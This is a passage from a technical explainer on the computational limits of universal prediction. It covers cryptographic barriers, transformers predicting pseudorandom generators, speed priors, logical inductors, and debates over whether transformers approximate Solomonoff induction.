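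An efficient predictor has an average total loss of nearly a million bits on the generator's output. Suppose one had an average loss of 990,000 bits over random keys, only 1 per cent better than guessing. We could then test whether a string came from the generator by running the predictor on it and classifying it as the generator's output if the total loss was below 999,900 bits. Probabilities sum to one, so the predictor can have a loss this low on at most $2^{-100}$ of all million-bit strings, and truly random bits would practically never pass. Almost 1 per cent of the generator's outputs would have to pass, or the average loss would be above 990,000 bits. The test would therefore distinguish the generator's output from coin flips, which no efficient test can do if the generator is secure.

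With GPT-3 as the predictor, the test would take a million forward passes, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, far fewer than a search over all keys. The same argument applies to a model that writes hidden reasoning before each bit, as long as the total work is feasible. Training on other outputs of the generator can teach a model how the generator works, but not the new key, which is independent of the training data.

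A predictor doesn't gain much by choosing what it observes. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, yield functions that no efficient test can tell from random ones. No efficient algorithm can therefore learn every circuit of polynomial size, even if it can ask for the circuit's output on any input it chooses. According to *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026), one-way functions also rule out an efficient universal learner, even one that gets polynomially many observations and is allowed a constant error.

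### Prediction is possible exactly when cryptography is not

Conversely, Impagliazzo and Levin (1990) announced in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances* that if one-way functions don't exist, then an efficient form of Solomonoff's predictor does. They use a time-limited version of M, where $M_T(x)$ is the probability that a universal machine, given coin flips as input and stopped after T steps, has printed a string beginning with x.

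Running the machine on given coin flips is easy. If every function that is easy to compute is also easy to invert, an efficient algorithm can take the data x and find coin flips that make the machine print x. Running the machine further with those coin flips produces a continuation of x. If the algorithm picks at random among all the coin flips that fit, each continuation appears with its conditional probability under $M_T$ given x. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) defines universal extrapolation as this ability to recover plausible coin flips.

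Impagliazzo and Levin's own sketch instead estimates $M_T(x)$ itself. Suppose one in every $2^{20}$ coin-flip strings makes the machine print x. A sample of about a million strings will probably include one that works. The formula ar + b, with a and b chosen at random, generates the sample by turning each short string r into a full-length one. The shortest r that works then has about 20 bits. For at least two-thirds of the choices of a and b, its length is within 3 of $-\log_2 M_T(x)$. Finding the shortest r again means inverting an easily computed function.

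They omitted the proofs, and Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, supplied what they call the first written one. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, had meanwhile found another equivalence. Together, these results mean that the following statements are either all true or all false:

- One-way functions do not exist.
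- An efficient algorithm estimates $M_T(x)$ as closely as we like for most strings x from any unknown source that can be sampled within time T.
- An efficient algorithm finds the length of the shortest program that prints x within a polynomial time limit, for nearly all uniformly random strings x.
- An efficient algorithm predicts most symbols of most sequences when a small, efficient random process has first chosen the source, which is itself efficient.

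All of these are claims about averages. In the last one, the process that chooses the source might draw the 256-bit key, and the predictor may fail for a few keys. The equivalence also depends on input length. If a function is hard to invert at some lengths and easy at others, the predictor would work only at the easy lengths. Hirahara and Nanashima deal with this by assuming that no function is hard to invert at infinitely many lengths.

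In this setting the predictor learns quickly. If the hidden state of the source has s bits, then $M_T$'s total excess loss is at most about s bits, as with M. The number of symbols the predictor needs is proportional to

$$\frac{s}{\varepsilon^2\delta},$$

where ε is the permitted error in the probabilities and δ the fraction of positions at which the error may be larger. With 256 hidden bits and 0.1 for both, this comes to 256,000 symbols, times a constant.

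Hirahara and Nanashima's predictor takes time exponential in the computational depth of the source's description. Computational depth is the number of bits by which a string's shortest description shrinks when we drop the time limit. A random key has almost none, since no description of it is much shorter than the key. A string is deep if a short program can print it, but only after a very long computation. For a very deep source, the predictor is no better than brute force. But an efficient random process with running time t has a chance of at most about $t \cdot 2^{-k}$ of producing anything with depth above k.

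Hirahara and Nanashima's later paper, *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (2025), removes the exception under a stronger assumption. If an efficient algorithm can approximate time-limited program length for every string, not just most, then an efficient predictor exists for every efficient source.

No one knows whether one-way functions exist. A proof that they do would also prove P ≠ NP, the best-known conjecture in complexity theory. But they might not exist even if P ≠ NP, because NP problems could be hard on average while every function that is easy to compute is also easy to invert. Impagliazzo named this possibility Pessiland because it would offer neither fast algorithms nor cryptography, but Hirahara and Nanashima call it a "wonderland for machine learning".

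Limiting memory instead of time avoids the cryptographic barrier. Impagliazzo and Levin point out that a version of M limited to S cells of memory covers nearly every source that can be sampled in that much memory, and that a machine with memory proportional to S can compute this version. The computation may take $2^S$ steps, which is enough to try every key.

### The best that an efficient predictor can do

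Even if one-way functions exist, a predictor could still succeed wherever any efficient predictor does. Hirahara and Nanashima's later paper constructs such a predictor without relying on any unproved assumption.

The predictor cuts the data into blocks of fixed length. To predict the next bit, it runs random programs that can read all the completed blocks, stopping each after a set number of steps. Once a program has reproduced the unfinished block, the predictor uses that program's next bit as its prediction. If the unfinished block has 20 bits so far, this takes a constant times about a million attempts. Because the block length doesn't grow with the data, the running time stays polynomial.

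The method works on any source whose blocks have short, fast descriptions on average, given everything before them. Hirahara and Nanashima prove that these are exactly the sources on which some polynomial-time algorithm can predict the next bit to any fixed accuracy. Efficient prediction and efficient compression therefore coincide, provided that the compressor also has to take the data in order. (A compressor that may look ahead can do better, as the generator that prints its own seed at the end illustrates.)

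This is weaker than universality in Solomonoff's sense. The error per symbol can be as small as we like, but it is fixed in advance, so the total excess loss may grow in proportion to the sequence's length. The user also has to choose a polynomial time limit high enough for the source, much as in Vovk's method.

The algorithm also needs an enormous amount of computation. Describing each block separately wastes at least about one bit per block. To reduce the waste to 0.01 bits per symbol, the blocks have to be about 100 bits long, and a prediction near the end of a block then takes around $2^{100}$ attempts. Hirahara and Nanashima concede that the algorithm may be too slow to be practical. They contrast it with large language models, which work well in practice but may not be optimal in this sense, and ask whether some algorithm could be both practical and optimal.

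### Transformers and pseudorandom numbers

Many generators in everyday use are not cryptographically secure, so nothing in the theory prevents a transformer from predicting them. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on linear congruential generators, which compute each number from the last by

$$x_{t+1} = (a x_t + c) \bmod m.$$

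For example, with a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, a generator that starts at 0 prints 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5 and so on, and returns to 0 after 16 numbers.

The test used values of a and c that never occurred in training, so the models had to infer them from the sequence in their context window. When the modulus m was the same in training and testing, the models succeeded for moduli up to $2^{32}$, and a single layer with one attention head was enough for a small modulus such as 2,048. When the test moduli were also new, the models succeeded up to $2^{16}$ but needed at least three layers, and accuracy dropped sharply with fewer.

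Tao and colleagues also worked out how the models do it. If m is a power of two and the sequence takes as long as possible to repeat, the last binary digit repeats every 2 numbers, the last two digits every 4, and the last three every 8. In the example, 8, 11, 10 and 5 come eight places after 0, 3, 2 and 13, and each pair agrees in its last three binary digits. A model can therefore look back $2^k$ places, copy the last k digits and predict only the rest. The accuracy of a one-layer model on m = 2,048 jumped at the 2nd, 4th, 8th, 16th number and so on, as this method implies. For other moduli, the models use the prime factors of m in a similar way. If m is unknown, they first estimate it from the context.

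During training, the models first learned to continue sequences that repeat within the window, which requires only copying. Much later, they suddenly became able to predict longer sequences and sequences with new moduli, which shows that they had learned rules and not just repetitions.

The context the trained models needed for high accuracy grew with the modulus, but more slowly. An algebraic method needs much less. If m is a known power of two and the sequence has the longest possible period, three consecutive numbers determine everything, because a is the second of their two differences divided by the first, modulo m. In the example, the differences are 3 and −1, and 5 is the only multiplier that turns 3 into −1 modulo 16. For 32-bit numbers, a predictor using this method would lose at most 96 bits in total, and M would lose at most a constant more. The trained models found a method that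 works but needs far more data than the best one.

Tao and colleagues mention that linear congruential generators form the core of more complicated ones such as PCG-64, which the Python library NumPy uses. PCG-64 scrambles the internal number before printing it, so the repeating digits are no longer in fixed places and a model can't use the copying method without first undoing the scrambling.

Imitating a generator is much easier than predicting one with an unknown seed. Li and Zeng (2025), in *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation*, prove that transformers with chain of thought can simulate both linear congruential generators and the Mersenne Twister, another widely used design. Their trained transformers produced numbers that passed most of a standard set of statistical tests from NIST, the American standards institute. Such tests are a poor guide to security. Anyone who has seen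 624 consecutive outputs of the standard Mersenne Twister can calculate all the later ones.

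## How do speed priors and logical inductors account for computing time?

A speed prior gradually lowers a program's weight as its running time grows, whereas a mixture with a fixed time limit gives a program its full weight if it finishes in time and none if it is even one step late. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to the results of computations it hasn't finished and revises them as it computes more.

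### Adding time to length

Leonid Levin's complexity measure Kt adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \bigl(|p| + \log_2 t(p,x)\bigr),$$

where t(p,x) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x. An extra bit of length costs as much as a doubling of the running time. This is a natural exchange rate for a blind search, because each extra bit also doubles the number of programs to try.

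Suppose two programs print the same data. One is 100 bits long and takes $2^{40}$ steps, about a trillion. The other is 120 bits long and takes $2^{10}$ steps, about a thousand. Adding each program's length to the base-2 logarithm of its running time, as in Kt, gives 140 for the first and 130 for the second. The longer program therefore scores lower, and so better, under Kt, whereas the shorter one scores better under Kolmogorov complexity, which doesn't include time.

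Kt is also computable, unlike Kolmogorov complexity. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* explains that the time term eventually rules out a short program that might run forever. For example, once a search has found a program whose length in bits plus $\log_2$ of its runtime is 130, it can abandon every 100-bit program that is still running after $2^{30}$ steps.

Levin search trades program length against running time at the same rate to solve problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as factoring a number. It runs all programs side by side, gives each a share of the time proportional to $2^{-|p|}$, and stops when an output passes the check. If a program $p$ solves the problem in $t$ steps, the search takes about $2^{|p|} \times t$ steps. The factor $2^{|p|}$ doesn't depend on the size of the problem, but for a 100-bit program it is about $10^{30}$.

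*Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, a 2000 report by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, removes the check and keeps all the outputs. The resulting algorithm, FAST, works in phases. Phase i runs every program p of at most i bits for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps. In phase 3, the two 1-bit programs get four steps each, the four 2-bit programs get two, and the eight 3-bit programs get one. The programs of each length use $2^i$ steps in total, so phase i takes $i\,2^i$ steps, a little more than twice as many as the phase before.

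A program finishes printing x in phase i if and only if its length plus the logarithm of its running time is at most i. In the example, FAST first prints the data in phase 130, using the 120-bit program. The 100-bit program doesn't finish until phase 140, by which time FAST has done about 1,100 times as much work.

FAST prints every computable sequence as quickly as the fastest program for it, up to a constant factor. It reaches a run of n ones in a number of steps roughly proportional to n. Listing all strings in order of length would also reach that run, but it would take about $n\,2^n$ steps.

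### Two ways to weight a program

Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that M gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. His alternative rests on a postulate from the earlier report: the total probability of everything that takes more than t steps to compute, even by the most efficient method, should be inversely proportional to t. Since each phase of FAST takes about twice as long as the last, he gave it half the probability. Within a phase he weighted programs by length, as M does:

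$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p \to_i x} 2^{-|p|}.$$

The inner sum covers the programs that print x in phase i. A program first does so when i is about $|p| + \log_2 t$, so the factor $2^{-i}$ already lowers its weight for both length and time. The inner sum then counts the length again. Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's prior is therefore the sum of $2^{-2|p|}/t$ over all programs that print x. They propose a prior that counts the length only once:

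$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}.$$

The table gives the weights of the two example programs.

| Prior | 100 bits, $2^{40}$ steps | 120 bits, $2^{10}$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| M | $2^{-100}$ | $2^{-120}$ |
| Schmidhuber's prior | $2^{-240}$ | $2^{-250}$ |
| $S_{Kt}$ | $2^{-140}$ | $2^{-130}$ |

If one program is 20 bits longer than another but $2^{30}$ times faster, M favours the shorter program by a factor of about a million. Schmidhuber's prior also favours the shorter program, by a factor of about a thousand, because it would favour the longer one only if that program were more than $2^{40}$ times faster. $S_{Kt}$ requires only a factor of $2^{20}$ to make up for the 20 extra bits, so it favours the faster program by a factor of about a thousand.

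GUESS, a procedure also from Schmidhuber's report, samples from his prior and shows where the double penalty comes from. It tosses a coin until the first heads and, if that takes i tosses, sets a budget of $2^i$ steps. It then runs a universal machine, tossing a coin whenever the machine needs an input bit and halving the budget each time. A long program is therefore unlikely both because all its bits have to come up right and because each bit halves the budget. Every value of i adds the same amount to the expected budget ($2^{-i} \times 2^i = 1$), so the average running time is infinite.

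As the data grow, the fastest programs come to dominate both priors. If a program p of length |p| prints n symbols in f(n) steps, programs that need at least g(n) steps have a combined weight in $S_{Kt}$ of at most $2^{|p|} f(n)/g(n)$ times the weight of p. This ratio goes to zero if g grows faster than f, though possibly very slowly. For a 100-bit program that takes n steps and other programs that take at least n², the bound stays above 1 until n reaches $2^{100}$.

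### Logarithmic regret

Suppose a 200-bit program prints a sequence and takes n³ steps for the first n symbols. Its weight in $S_{Kt}$ is $2^{-200}/n^3$, so the prior's total loss is at most

$$200 + 3\log_2 n \ \text{bits}.$$

After a million symbols, this bound is about 260 bits, compared with 200 for M. The corresponding bound for Schmidhuber's prior is about 460 bits, up to a constant. Unlike Vovk's predictor, neither prior needs to be given the exponent 3 in advance.

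The same kind of bound holds for $S_{Kt}$ on random sources. Filan and colleagues call a source estimable in polynomial time if a polynomial-time program computes an estimate of its probabilities that never falls below some fixed fraction of the true value. They prove that the expected regret of $S_{Kt}$ on any such source grows no faster than log n.

Their proof uses the sampler that turns coin flips into symbols by giving each string x an interval of width μ(x). Every interval contains a binary interval at least a quarter as wide, so some input of about $\log_2(1/\mu(x)) + 2$ bits makes the sampler print x. Because the sampler also runs in polynomial time on average, this input alone gives x a weight of at least μ(x) divided by a polynomial in n. Taking the logarithm turns the polynomial into a multiple of log n.

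The regret of $S_{Kt}$, as defined, grows without bound. Printing n symbols takes at least n steps, so $S_{Kt}(x)$ is at most M(x)/n, and its total loss is at least log₂ n bits higher than M's. Rescaling its probabilities to sum to one, as is done for M, would reduce this gap somewhat. If we count wrong guesses instead of bits, $S_{Kt}$ makes about log n errors on a deterministic sequence that a program can print in polynomial time. On a noisy source, the bound allows up to about $\sqrt{n \log n}$ more errors than an informed predictor makes.

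The proof fails for Schmidhuber's prior because counting the length twice turns μ(x) into μ(x)². The regret bound then includes the entropy of the data, which can grow in proportion to n. If the prior contained only the sampler for a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, squaring the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and rescaling them would give about 0.988 and 0.012. A predictor that used these numbers would be overconfident and lose about 0.18 extra bits per flip. The full prior sums over all programs, so this example doesn't prove that it predicts badly. In 2016, Filan and colleagues suspected that their theorem for random sources doesn't carry over to Schmidhuber's prior, but they left the question open.

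### The time needed to compute them

To approximate Schmidhuber's prior S(x), one can run FAST for k phases and add up the contributions to S(x). The remaining phases add at most $2^{-k}$. A program that prints the n bits of x one by one contributes about $2^{-2n}$, so about 2n phases are enough, and the computation takes time exponential in n.

For $S_{Kt}$, long programs are harder to ignore. There may be $2^{k+1}$ programs of k + 1 bits, each with a weight of $2^{-(k+1)}/(k+1)$ if it runs as fast as possible, so together they could contribute 1/(k + 1). This sum shrinks so slowly as k grows that the method may need about $2^n$ phases, each taking about twice as long as the last, which makes the total time doubly exponential. For 10 bits of data, leaving out constants and smaller factors, the upper bounds are about 40 million steps for Schmidhuber's prior and more than $10^{311}$ for $S_{Kt}$,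 though a better algorithm might exist.

No polynomial-time algorithm can closely approximate either speed prior. If one did, Putnam's trick could be used to construct a polynomial-time computable sequence on which the algorithm predicted every symbol wrongly, but both priors make few errors on sequences computable in polynomial time.

This argument still allows fast prediction on easier sequences. If a program p prints the first n symbols in f(n) steps, it contributes at least $2^{-2|p|}/f(n)$ to Schmidhuber's prior, so FAST can stop after about $2|p| + \log_2 f(n)$ phases. The total work is roughly $2^{2|p|} f(n)$, which is polynomial in n if f is. The predictor must also estimate the probability of the wrong next symbol. A program that runs p for n symbols and then prints any chosen bit is only slightly longer than p, so this estimate also takes polynomial time. For $S_{Kt}$, the same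 method still takes exponential time.

The constant $2^{2|p|}$ makes even the easy case impractical. The program for a cryptographic generator with a 256-bit key has to contain the key, so the constant is at least $2^{512}$, or about $10^{154}$. A speed prior penalises the time a program takes to run, which is short for such a generator, but not the time needed to find the program.

Cutting the sum short makes it easier to compute but weakens the theoretical guarantees. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) uses a version with programs of a fixed length, and states that this version is not guaranteed to converge to the full speed prior.

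### Why prefer fast programs?

In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber argues from the origin of the data. He imagines a "Great Programmer" who computes all possible universes, including ours. A programmer with limited resources would choose the most efficient method, FAST, and would be less likely to run its later phases. Observers in one of these universes should therefore expect their history to have a short and fast program. He considers other restrictions, such as allowing only polynomial-time programs, somewhat arbitrary.

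He predicts from this that events that look random, such as neutron decay, come from a short, fast pseudorandom generator. He also predicts that, if computing the universe takes time proportional to its age, the chance that it will last 1,024 times as long as it has so far is at most 1 in 1,024. He acknowledges that these predictions conflict with mainstream physics. They are also hard to refute, because no one can say how long to search for the generator before giving up.

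Even if we accept the story about the programmer, it doesn't settle how much weight program length should have. $S_{Kt}$ also satisfies the postulate, because it gives any string that takes more than t steps to compute less than 1/t of the weight that M would. The postulate therefore allows either choice between the 100-bit and 120-bit programs.

The choice of machine matters more for speed priors than for M. Switching to another universal machine changes M by at most a constant factor, but it can change running times by a power. If a different machine reduced every running time to its square root, the two programs would take $2^{20}$ and $2^5$ steps. Program length plus the base-2 logarithm of running time would be 120 for the shorter program and 125 for the longer one, so $S_{Kt}$ would give more weight to the shorter program.

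A more practical defence is that the penalty is small. Even if fast programs are no more likely to generate the data than slow ones, and the data come from a program that takes a trillion steps, the penalty adds only about 40 bits to the loss of $S_{Kt}$. The penalty becomes serious when the running time grows exponentially. If a program takes $2^n$ steps to print n binary symbols, the bound on total loss is |p| + n bits, which is worse than the n bits lost by guessing at random.

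Schmidhuber also reports that earlier work used a search procedure almost identical to GUESS to find the weights of small neural networks from a few training examples. On several toy problems, these networks generalised far better than those trained by the standard methods of the time. This shows that the bias can help when a simple solution exists, but toy problems can't show how often ordinary data has one.

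### Betting on unfinished computations

A speed prior assigns probabilities to data as if all the relevant programs had already run. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, ask what a predictor should believe before it has finished a computation. If the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, just as 1 + 1 = 2 does. Probability theory requires a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so an ideal Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. But someone who hasn't calculated the digit would reasonably give a 10 per cent probability that it is a 7.

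Logical induction treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the market sets a price for every sentence, while a slow process publishes more theorems. Traders buy and sell at these prices, and on day n a trader may use computing time polynomial in n.

A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without bound. For example, if the market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader could buy one share a day. Once the proof appeared, each new share would bring a guaranteed profit of 50 cents.

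A sentence could refer to its own price, such as "this sentence costs less than 50 cents today". It is true and worth $1 if it costs less than 50 cents, and false and worthless otherwise. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. With this restriction, they prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every process that publishes theorems.

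*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) summarises the reasoning behind the guarantees: if an efficient method can identify a pattern, a trader can profit from it until the prices reflect it. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but proving this for input n means running it for an enormous time. Writing down the claim for each n is easy. If the market kept pricing these claims below 99 cents, a trader could buy one, wait for the proof, make at least a cent and repeat. The price of the nth claim on day n must therefore approach $1, however long the proof takes to arrive.

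If no efficient method can find a pattern in a sequence of statements, their prices approach the fraction that are true. For digits of π so far out that no trader can predict them, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. Once there has been time to compute the digit, the price moves to $0 or $1.

A logical inductor can also predict ordinary data. For each bit of data, one adds a new symbol to the language that doesn't appear in the axioms. In the limit of infinite computing time, the inductor gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that M gives it, so it inherits M's guarantee up to a constant. It improves on M in one respect by giving positive probability to the set of all complete, consistent extensions of arithmetic. But these limiting probabilities aren't computable, and the theorem doesn't cover the prices on any particular day.

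A logical inductor can't run in polynomial time either. If it did, a trader could compute the day's prices itself instead of having to react continuously to them. The trader would know in advance whether "this sentence costs less than 50 cents today" was true, and could make at least 50 cents on each such sentence.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and one reason is that the theorems don't bound how long learning takes. A logical inductor still counts as one if we replace all its prices with zeros on any finite number of days, so a market whose prices have been wrong for a billion days may still satisfy the criterion. By contrast, a speed prior's regret on a 200-bit source has a definite bound after a million symbols.

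No computable formula can give the waiting time for every sentence. Suppose one gave, for every sentence and margin, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence was provable. We could then decide whether any sentence was provable by searching for a proof while watching its price. If the sentence was provable, the search would eventually find a proof. If not, its price would settle below $1 and eventually miss the deadline for some margin. But no algorithm can decide provability for arithmetic.

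## Which idealised predictor does a transformer most resemble?

The evidence suggests that a transformer resembles a Bayesian mixture over the kinds of source in its training data more closely than it resembles M. The mixture includes only the sources that the network has enough depth and memory to represent. Some researchers argue that transformers approximate M itself, even though no program can compute M and a forward pass has a fixed depth.

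### Four hypotheses

Young and Witbrock divide the claim that transformers approximate M into four hypotheses:

- Solomonoff's method is a good model of what transformers do.
- Transformers approximate it more closely than other predictors do, including other neural networks.
- The approximation holds when a trained transformer makes predictions.
- Gradient descent approximates Solomonoff's method during training, and does so better than other training methods.

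Young and Witbrock suggest that one way for a network to hold a mixture of programs is to take a network of the same shape for every Turing machine and average their weights, giving more influence to machines with a higher prior probability. But averaging the weights of networks doesn't average their predictions. For example, a network that multiplies its input by 1 twice returns the input, and so does one that multiplies it by −1 twice, but averaging their weights equally gives a network that always returns 0. Young and Witbrock point out a different difficulty, that all the machines would have to track their separate states in the same neurons.

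They also appeal to the lottery ticket hypothesis, that a randomly initialised network contains small subnetworks that can match the whole network's performance when trained alone. Since 1,058 neurons are enough to emulate a universal machine, they infer that a large random network already contains something close to any given Turing machine, and that training gives the relevant ones more influence. This inference goes well beyond the hypothesis, which is about subnetworks that learn well, not ones that already run a particular program.

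Young and Witbrock also offer weaker hypotheses in case the evidence goes against their original ones. Transformers might resemble Solomonoff's method with limited memory, or a mixture of simpler machines such as finite-state automata. Gradient descent might also find simpler kinds of machine sooner and so give them more weight. These versions fit the theorems much better, because a transformer with a fixed window and fixed precision is a finite-state machine.

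### Programs built from a language model

Wan and Mei (2025) claim to prove in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* that training a language model approximates M and that next-token prediction approximates prediction with M.

They start with a trained model and a string x. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can use the model's probabilities to store x in about $-\log_2 P(x)$ bits, where P(x) is the probability that the model gives to x. Wan and Mei combine the model, the compressed string, the number of decoding steps and a random seed s into a program. The program decompresses x and then continues it with text that the model generates from the seed. Every seed gives a different program whose output begins with x, so all these programs contribute to M(x). Adding up their contributions gives a computable quantity

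$$\overline{M}(x) = \sum_{s} 2^{-\ell(x,s)} \le M(x),$$

where ℓ(x,s) is the length of the program. A model with a lower loss compresses x into fewer bits, which raises $\overline{M}(x)$ towards M(x).

The inequality is correct, but it holds for every computable predictor. If we replace the language model with a predictor that treats each bit as a fair coin flip, the "compressed" string is just x, and the programs that store x literally also contribute to M(x). Dominance already guarantees that M(x) is at least a fixed fraction of the probability any computable predictor assigns to x. Wan and Mei's construction does not show how large the rest of M(x) is.

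The fixed fraction would normally be tiny, because the program has to contain the model's weights, which for GPT-3 take 2.8 trillion bits. Wan and Mei keep the trained weights out of the program by building them into the universal machine, which the theory allows because any universal machine will do. But M then depends on the model that is supposed to approximate it, and further training would require a new machine and therefore a new M.

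Wan and Mei derive their result about prediction by dividing $\overline{M}$ for the longer string by $\overline{M}$ for the shorter one. The quotient is the model's own next-token probability multiplied by a factor that is the same for every token, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. So $\overline{M}$ predicts as the language model does, as expected, since they built it from the language model. To conclude that M also predicts this way, they have to assume that $\overline{M}$ is close to M.

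(The factor they obtain is about 1/4 for long strings, because they allow two extra bits per token for arithmetic coding. The method needs only about two extra bits for the whole string. If it did need two per token, $\overline{M}$ would fall further behind M with every token, even with a perfect model.)

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, make the same criticism, that a rising lower bound on M need not converge to M. They report that a later version of Wan and Mei's paper states the convergence assumption explicitly. For a model with a fixed window, this assumption fails on the Champernowne sequence. In the long run the model loses at least one bit per symbol, so $\overline{M}$ shrinks towards zero, while M stays above a positive constant.

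Wan and Mei also tested a practical suggestion about which examples to put in a model's prompt. They compared examples whose correct label the model had given a low probability with examples whose correct label it had given a high one. The low-probability examples led to higher accuracy for all four models on all three classification tasks. The gain ranged from 13 percentage points for a 3-billion-parameter model on spam detection to 0.1 points for a 7-billion-parameter model on recognising emotions. However, one would expect this result without any theory of universal prediction, because a model can learn little from examples it already gets right. Wan and Mei also did not compare either set with randomly chosen examples.

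The proofs therefore show that one can turn a language model into programs that M includes. The claim that the model's predictions are close to M's still rests on analogy.

### What log loss rewards

Zenil and colleagues also argue from the training objective. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the predictor with the lowest log loss is the one that reproduces the distribution of the training data. Nothing in the loss weights programs by $2^{-|p|}$. They accept that a transformer could still learn a procedure like Solomonoff's, but the preference for short programs would have to come from the data, the architecture or the training method. (They promote a rival method that enumerates small programs, and their tests of 26 language models on the output of such programs also went against the comparison with M.)

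The preference can come directly from the training data. When Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of a universal machine, the best possible predictor was a bounded version of M, because that was the distribution that generated the data. For a model trained on ordinary text, suppose each document comes from some source, and a fraction $w_\nu$ of documents come from source ν. The predictor with the lowest expected loss on a new document is then the mixture ξ with these weights. It has the same form as Solomonoff's predictor, but it weights each source by its frequency in the training data instead of by the length of its program. If one document in a million comes from a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, this mixture's regret on that source is at most 20 bits, whereas the guarantee for M is about 1,000 bits. But if that source never occurs in training and no mixture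 of the others resembles it, the regret can grow without limit, while M's bound is still about 1,000 bits.

Feder and Urbanke's small transformers fit this description. They came close to the optimal mixture for their training sources but did badly on a kind of source absent from their training data. No one can write down the corresponding mixture for a large language model, because the sources of ordinary text and their frequencies are unknown.

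The attention formula also resembles a Bayesian average because it combines values using positive weights that sum to one. Chedid gives conditions under which these weights are posterior probabilities. In one set of conditions, the query equals the key of some unknown position plus Gaussian noise of a particular size, and positions with longer keys have a suitably higher prior probability. Even then, the hypotheses are positions in the context window rather than programs that might have produced the text. Chedid states that transformers and Solomonoff's method are not mathematically equivalent in general, and treats the similarity as a starting point for theory.

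### Averaging over networks

Lucius Bushnaq's *From SLT to AIT* compares M with a predictor that averages over every setting of a neural network's weights. The prior is uniform, so each weight is equally likely to take any value within some range. After each observation, Bayes' rule increases the influence of settings that predicted it well.

The total loss of this predictor after N predictions satisfies

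$$\text{total loss} \le \text{loss of } w^* + C(w^*,\varepsilon) + N\varepsilon$$

for any setting of the weights $w^*$ and any tolerance ε. Here C is the number of bits needed to locate $w^*$ in the space of weights. To calculate it, find the fraction of all settings that give every possible outcome the same probability as $w^*$ does, to within ε bits, on every possible input. C is minus the base-2 logarithm of this fraction. The proof works in the same way as for a mixture of programs.

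Suppose a network has 1,000 weights. In one solution, 900 of them have no effect on the output, and each of the other 100 must lie within a particular 1/1,024 of its range. Locating this solution takes 10 bits for each weight that matters, or 1,000 bits in total. A solution in which all 1,000 weights must be this precise would take 10,000 bits. The uniform prior therefore favours solutions that leave many weights free.

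M's preference for short programs has the same origin. Bushnaq starts with a uniform prior over programs of a single fixed length, say 1,000 bits. If a program reads only its first 100 bits, then the $2^{900}$ of the $2^{1000}$ programs that start with those bits behave identically, and their combined weight is $2^{-100}$. So a network can have a built-in preference for simplicity even though its size is fixed.

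The bound doesn't require the inputs to be independent samples from one distribution, as many results about learning do, so it covers a classifier that sees outdoor photographs first and indoor ones later. For this reason, networks count as close only if they agree on every possible input, which can make C much larger than if they had to agree only on typical inputs. A tolerance of ε = 0.001 also adds at most 1,000 bits over a million predictions. A smaller ε reduces this but increases C.

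### Exchanging networks for programs

The two bounds would be nearly interchangeable if two conjectures held. Bushnaq's first conjecture is that a mixture of programs with limits on time and memory does about as well as the mixture of networks. The program mixture's total loss would exceed that of any particular network by at most the bits needed to locate the network, the bits needed to describe the architecture as a program, and a small allowance for rounding. He thinks something like this is true because a program with enough time and memory can simulate any network.

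The second conjecture, the reverse of the first, is that the mixture of networks would do about as well as a time-limited program on data that the program predicts well. The mixture's extra loss would be the program's length plus a constant for setting up a simulated computer inside the network. If both conjectures were true, replacing programs with networks would be much like changing the programming language.

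Bushnaq expects the second conjecture to fail for many architectures. His definition of a neural network is broad enough to include a family of polynomials, and he doubts that a uniform prior over polynomials behaves much like one over programs. He originally thought the conjecture would hold for any architecture that can simulate a time-limited universal machine, as transformers with chain of thought can, but he hasn't been able to prove it even for them.

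The unused weights cause the difficulty. A program can leave bits unread, and those bits don't count toward its length, but every weight in a network normally takes part in the arithmetic. So either the simulated computer has to work whatever values the unused weights have, or the construction has to fix those values too, which takes more bits. Bushnaq's attempts always multiplied the program's length by a factor greater than one.

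If the factor were 2, a 1,000-bit program would take 2,000 bits and a million-bit program two million. The regret still wouldn't grow with the amount of data. But the penalty would grow with the length of the program, whereas changing the programming language adds the same number of bits for every program. The proofs that transformers are Turing-complete don't settle the conjecture, because they provide one suitable setting of the weights, and the conjecture depends on what fraction of all settings would work.

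### Simple functions and gradient descent

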